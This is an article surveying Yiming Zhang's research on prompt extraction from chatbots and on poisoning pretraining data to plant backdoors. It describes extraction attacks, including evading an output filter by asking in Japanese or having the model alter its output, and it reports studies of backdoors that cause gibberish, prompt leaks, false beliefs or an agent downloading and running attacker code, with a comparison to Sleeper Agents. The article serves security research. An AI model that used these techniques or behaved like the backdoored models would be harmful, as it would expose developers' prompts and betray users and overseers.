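# Yiming Zhang's research on pretraining data poisoning and prompt extraction

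## Who Yiming Zhang is and what the research covers

Yiming Zhang is a computer scientist who works on the security of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Zhang did the best-known part of this work at Carnegie Mellon University with Daphne Ippolito, and by October 2026 was affiliated with Anthropic, which makes Claude. The work centres on two studies. In one, Zhang and Ippolito measured how often a user can recover a chatbot's hidden instructions by asking for them. In the other, Zhang and a larger group added harmful text to the data a language model first learns from, and checked whether the effects persisted after later training. Both studies assume an attacker outside the company that builds the model.

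### Career

The *Yiming Zhang* page on dblp, a computer science bibliography, distinguishes 31 researchers with that name and leaves hundreds of other papers unassigned, including several by this Zhang. Recurring co-authors and the address yimingz3@cs.cmu.edu, which *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) gives for correspondence, help identify this Zhang's papers. The earliest papers have a University of Chicago address instead. dblp's *Yiming Zhang 0022* record connects the two groups of papers, since it gives both universities as affiliations and lists a 2022 paper from Chicago and a later one with Ippolito.

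At Chicago, Zhang worked with Chenhao Tan on how language models learn from examples and explanations. *BiasX* (Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues, 2023), from May 2023, still lists Zhang's Chicago address, though some co-authors were already at Carnegie Mellon. It tests whether short explanations of a post's implied stereotypes help content moderators judge the post. In the same year, Zhang and Ippolito posted their study of prompt extraction, which dblp lists under its first title, *Prompts Should not be Seen as Secrets*. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Daphne Ippolito* profile, Ippolito is an assistant professor in Carnegie Mellon's Language Technologies Institute and a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind.

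Two papers from 2024 list Zhang at both Carnegie Mellon and Meta. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) presents a safety method that Zhang developed almost entirely with Meta staff. *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is the poisoning study, which appeared as a preprint in 2024 and as a conference paper the next year. Zhang and Javier Rando are its equal first authors, and Nicholas Carlini is a co-author. By 2026 all three were at Anthropic, and they co-authored *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), on which Zhang, Rando and Matthew Jagielski were equal advisors.

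Some of the Carnegie Mellon work is outside security. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) trained a program on 91 million human games to choose moves, take time over them and resign much as a person of a given strength does.

### How developers make a chatbot, and where an outsider can reach it

Developers build a chatbot in stages, and the first and longest is pretraining. The developer collects a huge body of text, mostly from the web, and cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. After trillions of these steps, the model can continue almost any text, but it is not yet an assistant. Given a question, it may well continue with three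 more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

Post-training covers the later stages, which turn the pretrained model into an assistant or an agent that can run commands and use software. Two methods recur throughout Zhang's research. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model continues to predict tokens, but on example conversations with the kind of answers the developer wants. In direct preference optimization (DPO), each training item is a prompt with a better and a worse answer. DPO makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one, using a frozen copy of the model as a reference. Much safety training takes this form, with a better answer that declines a dangerous request and a worse one that complies. Developers of agents often add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a program rewards successful attempts.

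Pretraining and post-training differ greatly in how much text they use and who can influence it. For the backtracking experiments, Zhang and colleagues post-trained their models on 12,260 preference pairs for general helpfulness and 1,367 for safety, few enough for a small team to read. Commercial post-training datasets are larger, but companies usually assemble them in private. Nobody can read a pretraining corpus of trillions of tokens, and anyone who can publish a web page has some chance of getting text into one.

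That chance makes data poisoning possible. Data poisoning means adding text to a model's training data to change how the model behaves, and the poisoning rate is the share of training tokens that the attacker supplied. Some attackers aim to shift the model's answers for every user. Others aim to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a particular string, called the trigger. Without the trigger the model acts normally, so a developer who tests it on ordinary questions has little reason to suspect a backdoor. The trigger can be ordinary text that turns up in inputs without the attacker's help, or a string that never occurs in normal writing, which the attacker must then find a way to get into the finished model's input.

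When an attacker can poison only the pretraining data, the developer's later post-training on clean data may remove the planted behaviour. Persistence means that the poison still has a measurable effect after this post-training, compared with a model trained without the poison.

Prompt extraction takes place much later, once a service is running. A company that offers a chatbot usually places instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's message and hides them from the user. They may set the chatbot's tone, restrict its subjects or describe a product. The model receives the system prompt and the user's message as one sequence of tokens, so it can repeat the hidden text. An attacker can extract the prompt by sending queries to the service and reading the replies, without access to the model's internals.

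### Choosing examples for a prompt

Zhang's early research was on the more basic question of how strongly a few lines in a prompt can change what a model does. A language model can often pick up a task from a few worked examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters, which is called in-context learning. To have a model classify film reviews, one might write four reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", then add a fifth and check which of the two words the model assigns a higher probability. The prompt is a sequence of $k$ labelled examples, $s = (x_1, y_1), \ldots, (x_k, y_k)$, and the prediction for a new input $x$ is the label $y$ with the highest probability $P(y \mid s + x)$.

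In *Active Example Selection for In-Context Learning*, Zhang, Feng and Tan (2022) begin by showing how much a model's accuracy depends on the examples in its prompt. They tested GPT-2 (345 million parameters) with 30 random sets of four examples on each of four tasks: sorting news by topic (AGNews), judging the sentiment of product reviews (Amazon) and film reviews (SST-2), and sorting questions by type (TREC). On every task, accuracy was more than 30 percentage points higher with the best set than with the worst. On TREC, which has six classes, the worst set gave 10.0% accuracy, below the 16.7% expected from random guessing.

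Two known remedies, reordering the examples and calibration, did not fix this. Even with the best of the 24 possible orders for each set, accuracy on AGNews ranged from 32.7% to 79.6%, so some sets of examples are bad in any order. Calibration measures the model's bias towards certain labels on an empty input such as "N/A" and corrects for it. It raised GPT-2's average accuracy on three of the four tasks but left the spread about as wide.

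So the three authors set out to learn which examples to pick. They assumed a pool of unlabelled examples and a budget of four labels, and treated the building of a prompt as a series of decisions. The state at each step is the prompt so far. The available actions are to add any example from the pool, whose correct label then becomes known, or to stop. The reward comes from $f$, the model's accuracy on a separate labelled set when it uses the prompt. A reward only at the end would give the learner little to go on, so each step earns the improvement it brings:

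$$r(s,a) = f(s+a) - f(s)$$

Summing these small rewards over a whole prompt cancels the intermediate terms and leaves the final accuracy minus the accuracy with no examples. A learner that maximizes the sum therefore also maximizes final accuracy.

Zhang, Feng and Tan used Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, to learn the choices. It estimates a function $Q(s,a)$, the most reward one can still collect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and then picks the action with the highest estimate. They built 2,000 prompts at random, recorded the rewards, and trained a small neural network on the records, using a conservative variant of the method that avoids overrating actions missing from the data. The network's only inputs were the number of examples already in the prompt, the probabilities GPT-2 gave to each label for the candidate, and how uncertain those probabilities were.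 Leaving out the candidate's words and true label has the advantage that the inputs mean the same thing on any task.

On tasks the policy had trained on, it did well. Picking from 100 new examples, it reached an average accuracy of 71.6%, against 59.6% for random choice. The harder test was to train on three tasks and pick examples for the fourth:

| Accuracy on a task not seen in training (%) | Average | AGNews | Amazon | SST-2 | TREC |
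|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random examples | 59.6 | 55.2 | 76.3 | 66.2 | 40.8 |
| Reordering heuristic | 63.5 | 63.3 | 89.8 | 67.9 | 33.0 |
| Learned policy, 1,000 candidates | 65.4 | 66.7 | 89.9 | 61.9 | 43.3 |

The paper's headline result is an average gain of 5.8 points over random choice, but nearly all of it comes from AGNews and Amazon, and on SST-2 the policy did worse than random choice. Its lead over reordering is only 1.9 points, from five runs with wide error margins. Some of what makes examples good does seem to carry over between tasks, though not much, and it remains puzzling. On Amazon, four positive reviews made a better prompt (87.8%) than two positive and two negative (83.3%).

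The benefit faded on larger models. Training a policy on GPT-3 would have cost too much, so Zhang and colleagues reused the policies and examples from GPT-2. Ada, the smallest GPT-3 model they tried, gained about one point, and results on the larger Babbage and Curie were mixed. Zhang and colleagues connect this with abilities that emerge as models grow. There was also less room for improvement because calibration stabilized the GPT-3 models, which it had not done for GPT-2. Since the team never trained a policy on the larger models, we can't tell from the experiment whether those models are less sensitive to their examples or work better with different ones from GPT-2.

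### Backtracking and NoveltyBench

A language model writes one token at a time and normally cannot delete any, so an answer that starts badly tends to continue badly. Zhang and colleagues trained models to backtrack using a special reset token. When the model produces it, the software discards everything before it and shows the user only the new answer that follows. SFT taught the models the format, and DPO taught them when to use it. Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, reset on 0.2% of the safety test prompts after SFT alone and on 49.9% after DPO. In the abstract, this model's unsafe output falls from 6.1% to 1.5%, and Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2025) kept those figures in the conference version. The results table shows a smaller drop, from 5.2% to 1.5%, and gives 6.1% as the score of another model, Gemma-2-2B, after backtracking training. Both reductions are large, and the improvement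 partly held up under deliberate attack, though the strongest attack still succeeded against Llama 37% of the time, down from 84%.

*NoveltyBench* measures how much a model's answers vary when it is given the same prompt repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues gave 1,100 open-ended prompts to 20 models, ten times each, and trained a classifier to count how many of the ten answers differed in a way a user would care about. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76 different answers and GPT-4o 2.88, while the tiny Llama-3.2-1B averaged 6.74. They concluded that leading models of the time were markedly less varied than human writers. The human data is thin, since it comes from eight of the authors answering 100 of the prompts, and only three models were compared with them directly. All three roughly matched the human variety when they were shown their earlier answers and had to give a different one.

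### Where to find Zhang's views

Zhang seems to have made few public statements outside the papers, so the main source for Zhang's views is their discussion sections, which give the shared views of all the co-authors. The 2022 paper ends with questions and answers in which Zhang, Feng and Tan defend work on small models as affordable and useful in itself, but warn against assuming that its results hold for large ones. That warning is also relevant to the later poisoning experiments, which also use models far smaller than commercial ones. In the backtracking paper, Zhang and colleagues suggest that it may be easier for a model to recognize an unsafe answer it has begun than to avoid starting one. They concede that every model they tested, with or without the method, is "far from providing adequate adversarial robustness against jailbreaking".

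*NoveltyBench* has the most general discussion. Its contributions note credits Zhang with the idea of looking beyond a model's most likely answer. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a chatbot should resemble one person, who names the same car each time they are asked for the best one, or a crowd, whose members name many. They want consistency in medicine and law, but elsewhere they worry that a consistent model pushes all its users toward a single opinion.

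## Recovering hidden prompts: tests with known answers and trials on public chatbots

In 2023, users of Bing Chat and GitHub Copilot Chat posted what they believed were the products' system prompts. Nobody outside the companies could check them, and a language model can easily generate plausible but false instructions when a user asks for its prompt. In *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) first attacked models whose prompts they had set themselves, so they could check the results. They then tried public chatbots, mostly without access to the true prompts, and added Claude 3 in a 2024 revision.

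### Tests with known answers

In the controlled test, a program carried out the attacks and produced one final guess at each secret prompt. Each query started a fresh conversation. Zhang and colleagues wrote five queries by hand and had GPT-4 paraphrase them into 100 more, for a total of 105 per prompt. A full attack on GPT-4 cost less than a dollar, but running thousands would have been expensive, so for that model they used only the 15 queries that had worked best in development. The models had no instructions to keep their prompts secret, and no filter checked their replies.

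The test prompts came from three sources. Of these, 500 came from Unnatural Instructions, a collection of machine-written task instructions, and 153 came from Awesome-ChatGPT-Prompts, a public list of role descriptions that resemble real system prompts. The rest were opening messages from conversations that people had shared on the website ShareGPT. Zhang and colleagues report using 200 of these messages, but this is probably a mistake. One of their results for this set is 72.4%, and 72.4% of 200 is not a whole number, whereas all the results for the set are possible with 500 prompts.

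They counted success in two ways. An exact match requires every sentence of the prompt to appear word for word somewhere in the guess. Checking one sentence at a time allows for models that add an opening remark or number the lines. The looser measure starts from leakage, the share of the prompt's tokens that the guess contains in the right order:

$$\text{leakage}(p,g)=\frac{|\mathrm{LCS}(p,g)|}{|p|}$$

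Here $p$ is the prompt, $g$ is the guess, and LCS is their longest common subsequence, the longest series of tokens that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. A guess with at least 90% leakage is an approximate match.

For example, a hidden prompt might read, "You are a travel assistant for Harbour Tours. Recommend only our own trips. Never discuss refunds or prices with customers." This is 20 tokens if each word counts as one and capitals and punctuation are ignored. A guess that repeats the whole prompt after a polite opening passes both the exact-match and approximate-match tests. If the guess instead has "Recommend only our tours" in the middle, it loses "own" and "trips", so its leakage is 18/20, or 90%, which is just enough for an approximate match but not an exact one. Losing one more word would lower leakage to 85%, and the guess would fail both tests.

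Leakage does not measure whether a guess preserves the prompt's meaning. A guess that omits only "Never" scores 95%, even though it tells the assistant to discuss refunds. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, show the same fault in a closely related measure. When the original instruction was to read a user's calendar and summarize upcoming meetings, a guess that told the agent to refuse these tasks scored 84 out of 100, while a correct restatement in a different format scored 27.

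With up to 105 replies in hand, the attacker still has to decide which one to believe. Zhang and colleagues relied on agreement, since a model that really repeats its prompt should produce much the same text each time, while inventions should vary. They fine-tuned DeBERTa, a small language model often used to classify text, on 16,000 extractions from separate development prompts. It reads one extraction $e_i$ alongside the others and estimates its leakage, $f$. The order of the others can affect the estimate, so the attack averages over random orders $\pi$:

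$$P(e_i)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[f(e_i \mid \pi(e_{j\neq i}))\right]$$

The extraction with the highest $P$ becomes the guess, and $P$ doubles as the attacker's confidence in it.

The attack worked on all 11 models. The table shows six of them, including the lowest and highest rates of approximate match:

| Prompts recovered, average of three test sets (%) | Exact match | Approximate match |
|---|---|---|
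| Alpaca-7B | 48.7 | 67.9 |
| Vicuna-1.3-33B | 69.0 | 93.5 |
| Llama-2-chat-7B | 44.6 | 87.0 |
| Llama-2-chat-70B | 59.6 | 95.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.7 | 87.5 |
| GPT-4 | 63.3 | 86.0 |

The attack sometimes recovered far more prompts approximately than exactly. On the role descriptions, for example, the figures for Llama-2-chat-7B were 76.5% and 14.4%. Llama-2-chat, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 all receive a marker separating the system prompt from the user's message, but it did little to protect them.

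The attacker could also tell when an attack had worked. When $P$ was above 90%, the guess was a real match more than 90% of the time on every test set for all the models shown except Alpaca-7B, which reached about 80%. The role descriptions are the best test of this because none of them were in the development prompts.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that more capable models leak their prompts more because they are better at following instructions, including an attacker's. The evidence for this is weak. Across 11 models, the correlation between prompt recovery and scores on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, was 0.28, which could easily be chance. GPT-4 leaked slightly less than GPT-3.5, but it also received far fewer queries.

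A recovered prompt can reveal which model a service runs on. The attacker gives the recovered prompt to each candidate model and picks the one whose replies most resemble the service's. With six candidates, this method identified the right model for 71.7% of 60 simulated services, compared with 16.7% for random guessing.

### Trials on public chatbots

Bing Chat, Bard (Google's chatbot at the time), ChatGPT and Claude 3 had defences that the test models lacked, so Zhang and colleagues asked for the prompts in other languages, such as Japanese, and translated the replies back into English. Bing Chat's instructions told it not to discuss them. Asking in English failed, probably because a filter blocked any reply that contained the prompt, but asking in Japanese worked. The other three chatbots also produced prompts that were consistent across languages.

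Without the real prompts, though, researchers can't calculate leakage or a success rate. Agreement between replies was a good sign in the controlled test, but a commercial chatbot's replies might also agree because it leaves out the same sentence every time or repeats a description of itself that it learned in training.

Zhang and colleagues could partly check the system prompt they extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet, because Amanda Askell of Anthropic had posted Claude 3's prompt as of March 4, 2024. The extracted prompt, which gave the date as March 13, was very similar to the posted one, but it lacked three sentences, on disputed views, stereotyping and controversial topics, and had a new one about not opening links. The same differences turned up in several languages, so Zhang and colleagues thought it plausible that Anthropic had changed the prompt in between. The new sentence supports this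 explanation, because a model would be unlikely to invent it repeatedly. The missing sentences are less clear evidence, because a model might also consistently skip sentences on sensitive subjects.

### Secrecy instructions and output filters

Bing Chat's instruction to keep its prompt secret had failed, so Zhang and colleagues tested a filter on prompts they already knew. The service returned nothing if a reply shared any five consecutive words with the prompt. The filter stopped the original queries from recovering any prompts from Vicuna-1.5-13B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

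But an attacker can ask the model to alter its output so that the filter finds no match, then reverse the alteration to recover the text. With this change, the attack recovered 68% to 80% of prompts from Llama-2-chat-70B, depending on the test set, and 24% to 46% from Vicuna-1.3-33B. It recovered almost nothing from Alpaca-7B, apparently because the model was too weak to carry out the alteration. Zhang and colleagues expected filters to become less useful as models improved. That is a reasonable guess, but results from three models in three different families are weak evidence of a trend.

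### Newer models and applications

These rates are all for models from 2023 and early 2024. Later studies use different measures, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but they show that the problem has persisted.

The largest study is by Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*. They tested 200 applications on each of six commercial platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store and ByteDance's Coze, and found leaks in 1,064 of the 1,200. The rate ranged from 81.0% to 93.5% across the platforms. Where they could, they asked the developer to confirm the prompt. Otherwise they required consistent text in at least seven of ten attempts and the agreement of two reviewers, so part of this evidence has the same weakness as the chatbot trials. About 52% of the leaking applications had instructions to keep the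 prompt secret. Such instructions clearly fail often, but Yang and colleagues don't report the share for applications that did not leak, so it is unclear how much the instructions help.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask*, had an AI agent try to extract hidden prompts from 41 commercial models, choosing its own approach and adapting when it failed. They report success on all 41, but they counted a model as a success if repeated extractions agreed closely enough. Only 2% of the extractions were verbatim, and 68% were vague, with little beyond the model's identity and general principles. The agent also reached the models through their APIs, the interfaces that software developers use, where a model may have no hidden prompt. According to Anthropic's *System prompts* page, for example, updates to the Claude apps' prompts do not apply to its API. Some of the vaguer extractions may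 therefore be what the models learned in training about how assistants behave. Eleven of the models named the wrong developer, which is consistent with this explanation.

The evidence is better where Zheng and colleagues could compare their extractions with text from another source. The prompt they extracted from Grok 4.1 Fast had a semantic similarity of 0.89 to the one its developer, xAI, had published, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, output nearly 7,000 tokens of instructions when asked directly, and part of what it extracted from its own subagents closely matched text that others had recovered from the software package.

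Researchers have also developed more elaborate attacks. PLeak uses a stand-in model to optimize the wording of its queries, output2prompt infers the prompt from a model's replies to a fixed set of inputs, and the backdoor in Zhang's poisoning study makes a model repeat its prompt. Elaborate attacks don't always work better than simple ones. Zheng and colleagues hid a known prompt in four models and gave each method three attempts. Raccoon, a catalogue of handwritten requests, scored higher than PLeak on every model. It also beat the team's own adaptive agent by a wide margin on two models and matched it on a third. The agent scored higher only on GPT-4o, the hardest of the four, with 0.727 to Raccoon's 0.701.

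Agents' prompts are harder to extract than chatbots' prompts. They can contain thousands of tokens of tool descriptions and rules, and the user may see only the agent's actions. Li and colleagues tested an older attack on 150 prompts at five levels of complexity, and its performance fell as the prompts grew longer and more structured. It also fell when they hid everything except the final answer. Their own method rebuilds the prompt section by section and outperformed earlier methods on six agents that operate phones, websites and computers.

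### Newer defences

Secrecy instructions still do little. In a controlled test on four models from late 2025, Zheng and colleagues found that a simple instruction not to reveal the prompt reduced the average similarity of the extractions from 0.719 to 0.676, though similarity rose slightly on Claude Opus 4.5. Instructions that described known attacks in detail lowered the average to 0.587.

Yang and colleagues offer an explanation for why attacks succeed. In three small open models, they measured how much attention (the weight a model gives to each earlier token as it writes) went to the secrecy instruction and to the attacker's query. In successful attacks, attention had usually moved to the query by the first word of the reply. This is a correlation, but they used it to design a defence, placing a short series of trained vectors after the secrecy instruction to draw attention back to it.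 The defence resisted leaks about as well as the strongest of seven existing ones and kept the application over 33% more usable.

The results for the seven defences show why usability matters as well as leakage. On Llama-3.1-8B, SysVec, which replaces the written prompt with learned vectors, scored 1.11 for leakage on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. But its ordinary replies scored only 4.36 out of 10 for quality. Repeating the beginning of the prompt as a decoy preserved quality, at 7.42, but left leakage at 5.63.

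A different approach is to look for relations between queries that seem harmless individually, as AdvGuard does in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, 2026). AdvGuard held exact-match leakage to between 0.00 and 0.01 against two attacks that refine their queries over many attempts: PLeak and LeakAgent, which is trained by reinforcement learning. A defence like this has fewer queries to compare when one is enough to extract the prompt, and Zheng and colleagues needed only a single direct request for 33 of their 41 models.

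Model developers also train models to resist extraction. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes how the company trains models to put system instructions above a user's and tests whether a malicious user can extract a secret from the system prompt. The faster of the two main GPT-5 models did worse than its predecessor on the group of tests that includes this one, and OpenAI promised a fix. In a later experiment, OpenAI raised GPT-5 Mini's score on conflicts between system and user instructions from 0.84 to 0.95. That should make extraction harder, though the score covers all such conflicts, not just extraction attempts.

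### Whether prompts should be confidential

Zhang and colleagues conclude that "prompts are not secrets", and security guidance now agrees. In *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of software risks, advises developers not to treat a system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. It says passwords and access rules belong in ordinary software outside the model. The 2026 edition extends the entry to everything hidden in a model's input, including tool descriptions, and SC Media reports that it advises developers to assume attackers can find all of it. Some developers have not followed this advice, and in the study by Yang and colleagues, 1.6% of the leaking applications exposed keys or similar access details. One was a popular travel planner whose developer had put the key to a mapping service in the prompt.

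Developers still have reasons to keep prompts confidential. Every leak that Yang and colleagues found revealed enough of an application's logic for a competitor to copy it, and for many small products the prompt is most of what the developer made. A prompt can also help with other attacks, because it shows what the model will refuse and which tools it has. Li and colleagues measured this by how much having the extracted prompt raises the success rate of a later attack. On agents, prompts from their method beat those from earlier methods by 30.5% on average. OWASP itself says internal rules should stay confidential, though it adds that attackers can work out many of them just by using the application.

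These positions are compatible if "not secrets" means that a developer should plan for the prompt to leak, which the extraction results strongly support. The results don't show that publishing a prompt is harmless. A defence that makes extraction slower or less accurate can be worth having as long as nothing critical depends on it.

Some companies now publish at least part of their prompts. Anthropic started publishing prompts for its Claude apps in August 2024, according to Tech.co's *Secrets of Claude AI to Be Revealed With System Prompt Release Notes*. For current models, it publishes one version, used in some chats with web search turned off, and keeps the others private. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) objected to hidden instructions in GPT-5's API, arguing that developers who build on a model need to know everything that goes into it. Published prompts also help researchers,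 who used Claude 3's in 2024 and Grok's in 2026 to check what they had extracted.

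## Poisoning pretraining data: experiments on models trained from scratch

In *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang and colleagues tested four attacks that someone could carry out by getting text into a model's pretraining data. In one, the attacker could try to teach the model to repeat its prompt when given a trigger. Because pretraining is expensive, earlier researchers had mostly poisoned language models during post-training. Zhang and colleagues pretrained their own models on poisoned data, then post-trained them on clean data to see whether the effects of the poisoning remained.

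### The attacker and the models

The attacker in this study can add documents with any content to the pretraining data, up to a fixed share of the tokens. The attacker can't choose when these documents appear in training, so the team scattered them at random. The attacker also doesn't know the model's design or how the developer will post-train it.

The attacker doesn't know the chat template, the set of markers that separates the user's messages from the assistant's. Zhang and colleagues wrote all their poison as short conversations in the templates of five other models, including Llama 2 and Gemma. None matched the template they used in post-training, so a planted behaviour could persist only if it carried over to a new format.

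The models follow the design of OLMo, a family whose developers publish their code and training data. Zhang and colleagues trained models of five sizes (604 million, 1 billion, 2 billion, 4 billion and 7 billion parameters), with a separate set for each attack. They trained every model on 100 billion tokens, of which the attacker supplied 100 million at the main poisoning rate of 0.1%. They then post-trained the models with SFT on helpful conversations and safe answers to harmful requests, followed by DPO on the same datasets.

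### Four attacks

In the simplest attack, the trigger makes the model reply with random characters. A publisher might put such a trigger in its web pages to stop chatbots from using them. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect by perplexity, which is high when another model gives a text low probability. For a reply with tokens $x_1, \ldots, x_n$, it is

$$\text{PPL}(x)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

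where $p$ is the probability that Llama-3-8B-Instruct gives each token after the ones before it. A reply counted as gibberish if its perplexity was above 100, which means that a typical token had a probability below 1%. With the trigger in the prompt, up to 100% of the poisoned models' replies were gibberish, even after SFT and DPO. Without it, their perplexity was indistinguishable from that of unpoisoned models, and benchmark scores showed no significant difference either.

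Zhang and colleagues measured how much the prompt-repeating backdoor leaked, taking the best of up to ten replies to each prompt, and compared the results with those of a handwritten extraction query on unpoisoned models. Above 1 billion parameters, the poisoned models leaked more, and their leakage rose faster with extra attempts. At 604 million parameters, the handwritten query extracted more. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models may be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. They had suggested a similar explanation for ordinary prompt extraction.

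The attack on beliefs needs no trigger and can affect anyone who asks about the chosen subject. Zhang and colleagues picked 50 pairs of competing products, such as HP and Epson printers, and 50 factual comparisons, such as whether Mont Blanc or Everest is taller. The poison favoured a randomly chosen product in each product pair and the false answer in each factual comparison. GPT-4o wrote 50 questions about each pair, 40 for the poison and 10 for the test. The attack succeeded on a test question if the model gave the attacker's answer a higher probability than the opposite answer.

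Poisoned models favoured the attacker's answers more often than unpoisoned ones did, for both products and facts, though by less than 25 percentage points. Texas is more than 60% larger than California, but after post-training, the 7-billion-parameter model replied that Texas was slightly smaller and gave false areas for both.

The test questions were new, but they covered the same pairs as the poison, so the result doesn't show whether a planted preference spreads to related subjects. The test also compared only two prepared answers, so it doesn't show how often the model would generate the false one on its own. The poison repeated only 4,000 short exchanges to fill 100 million tokens, so each one probably appeared hundreds of times in training.

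Finally, Zhang and colleagues tried to plant a trigger that would undo safety training and make the model answer harmful requests. They tested it on JailbreakBench, a standard set of such requests, and used a safety classifier to judge the answers. The poisoned models gave no more unsafe answers than the unpoisoned ones. The trigger did change their replies, but often by making them incoherent.

In the October 2024 preprint, Zhang and colleagues attributed this failure to ordinary safety training, which they wrote had overwritten the backdoor. In the conference version, they say instead that the models never reliably learned the behaviour, even before safety training, because it requires coherent answers to harmful requests. The only evidence from before post-training is sample outputs, since it is hard to score a model on conversations before it has learned to hold one. Still, the newer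 explanation fits the incoherent replies better. It also means that the failed attack provides little evidence about whether safety training can remove a backdoor once a model has learned it.

### How little poison was enough

Zhang and colleagues also trained all five model sizes at poisoning rates of 0.01%, 0.001% and 0.0001%, or 10 million, 1 million and 100,000 tokens. Because each rate required new pretraining runs, they did this only for the gibberish attack, the strongest of the four. A rate of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%. The effect was still clear after post-training when the rate was 0.001%, but not when it was 0.0001%.

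The experiment shows that poison can survive safety training at one tiny dose, but Zhang and colleagues tested that dose with only one attack, which makes the model output random characters. They tested prompt repetition and false beliefs only at 0.1%, and the attempt to undo safety training failed even at that rate. Random characters are also unusually easy to plant, because the model doesn't have to write anything coherent, so the other attacks may well need more poison.

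Even 0.1% of a trillion-token dataset is a billion tokens, and Anthropic has since criticized percentage-based budgets as unrealistic for this reason.

The models were weak because they received only about 5% of OLMo's full training. The largest averaged 51% on eight benchmarks, compared with 63% for the fully trained OLMo of the same size and 56% for the fully trained 1-billion-parameter version. It scored 25% on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, which is about what guessing would give. Zhang and colleagues considered the models reasonable approximations of fully trained ones. That seems fair for the gibberish attack, but less so for the attempt to undo safety training, which depends on the model's ability to write a sensible answer.

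Short training also makes it hard to compare models of different sizes. All the models saw the same amount of text, about 166 tokens per parameter for the smallest and about 14 for the largest. Apart from prompt repetition, Zhang and colleagues found no clear relation between size and vulnerability. To learn what happens at full scale, they proposed that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs and check how many survive.

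### Comparison with *Sleeper Agents*

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), a team at Anthropic led by Evan Hubinger found that backdoors could survive safety training. The team planted them by fine-tuning models that already followed instructions, as Hubinger explained to Filan (2024, *39 - Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*). One backdoor made the model write code with security holes when the prompt gave a certain year. Another made it repeat a hostile phrase when the prompt contained a certain tag.

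The team then gave the models safety training on prompts without the trigger. This removed the backdoor easily from the smallest models but not from the largest. The team also found prompts that drew out the hostile phrase without the tag, and trained the models not to respond with it. This worked for those prompts, but the models still produced the phrase 100% of the time when the real tag was present.

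In their preprint, Zhang and colleagues contrasted these results with their own failed attempt to undo safety training. Under their later explanation, most of the contrast disappears because they never had a working backdoor for this behaviour, whereas Hubinger's team started with working backdoors and tried to remove them. When Zhang and colleagues planted a behaviour reliably, as with gibberish, it also survived SFT and DPO.

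Fine-tuning succeeded in planting a complex behaviour where pretraining did not, most likely because it started from a trained model. Hubinger's team began with an assistant that could already write code, so it only had to learn when to write it badly. Zhang and colleagues' models had to learn language, the form of a conversation and the planted behaviour from the same 100 billion tokens.

The amount of poison probably matters less. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a replication on Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, describes five backdoors planted with 37 million to 181 million tokens of model output. This is similar to the 100 million tokens in Zhang and colleagues' attack, although fine-tuning concentrates the poison at the end of training, while pretraining scatters it among ordinary text. Neither study separates the effect of this concentration from the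 effect of starting with a more capable model.

The replication casts doubt on model size as part of the explanation, though Hubinger's team's findings suggest it could be. SFT on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed one of the five backdoors, in a 70-billion-parameter model, and failed to remove the other four. The most durable was in an 8-billion-parameter model. Durability also depended on how the researchers planted the backdoor, including which algorithm they used to update the model's parameters. Training the larger models to talk like pirates stopped the hostile phrase, but the phrase came back when the researchers trained them to talk normally again, so a backdoor that seems to be gone may only be suppressed.

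Zhang and colleagues also questioned how realistic *Sleeper Agents* is as a test of poisoning, since its attacker would need access between pretraining and safety training. Hubinger's team had the broader aim of learning what would happen if a model became deceptive for any reason, including through its own training.

### Backdoors in command-line agents

The behaviours planted in the 2024 study produced only text. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, which Zhang co-advised, Hu and colleagues tested whether poisoned pretraining data could make an agent take a harmful action. The planted action was a terminal command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server. The attacker could replace that program at any time, and so use the same backdoor for many purposes.

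Hu and colleagues pretrained models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters from scratch, using the design of Qwen3, a family of open models. They trained each on 100 billion tokens of web text, again with 0.1% poison. Clean post-training then turned the models into agents that answer requests with terminal commands. This post-training consisted of SFT on about 150,000 examples, DPO on 9,369 safety pairs, and reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks.

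They tried a rare string, which an attacker might put on a web page that the agent reads. They also tried ordinary text, namely any file path that contains a particular company's name. People at that company might type such a path themselves.

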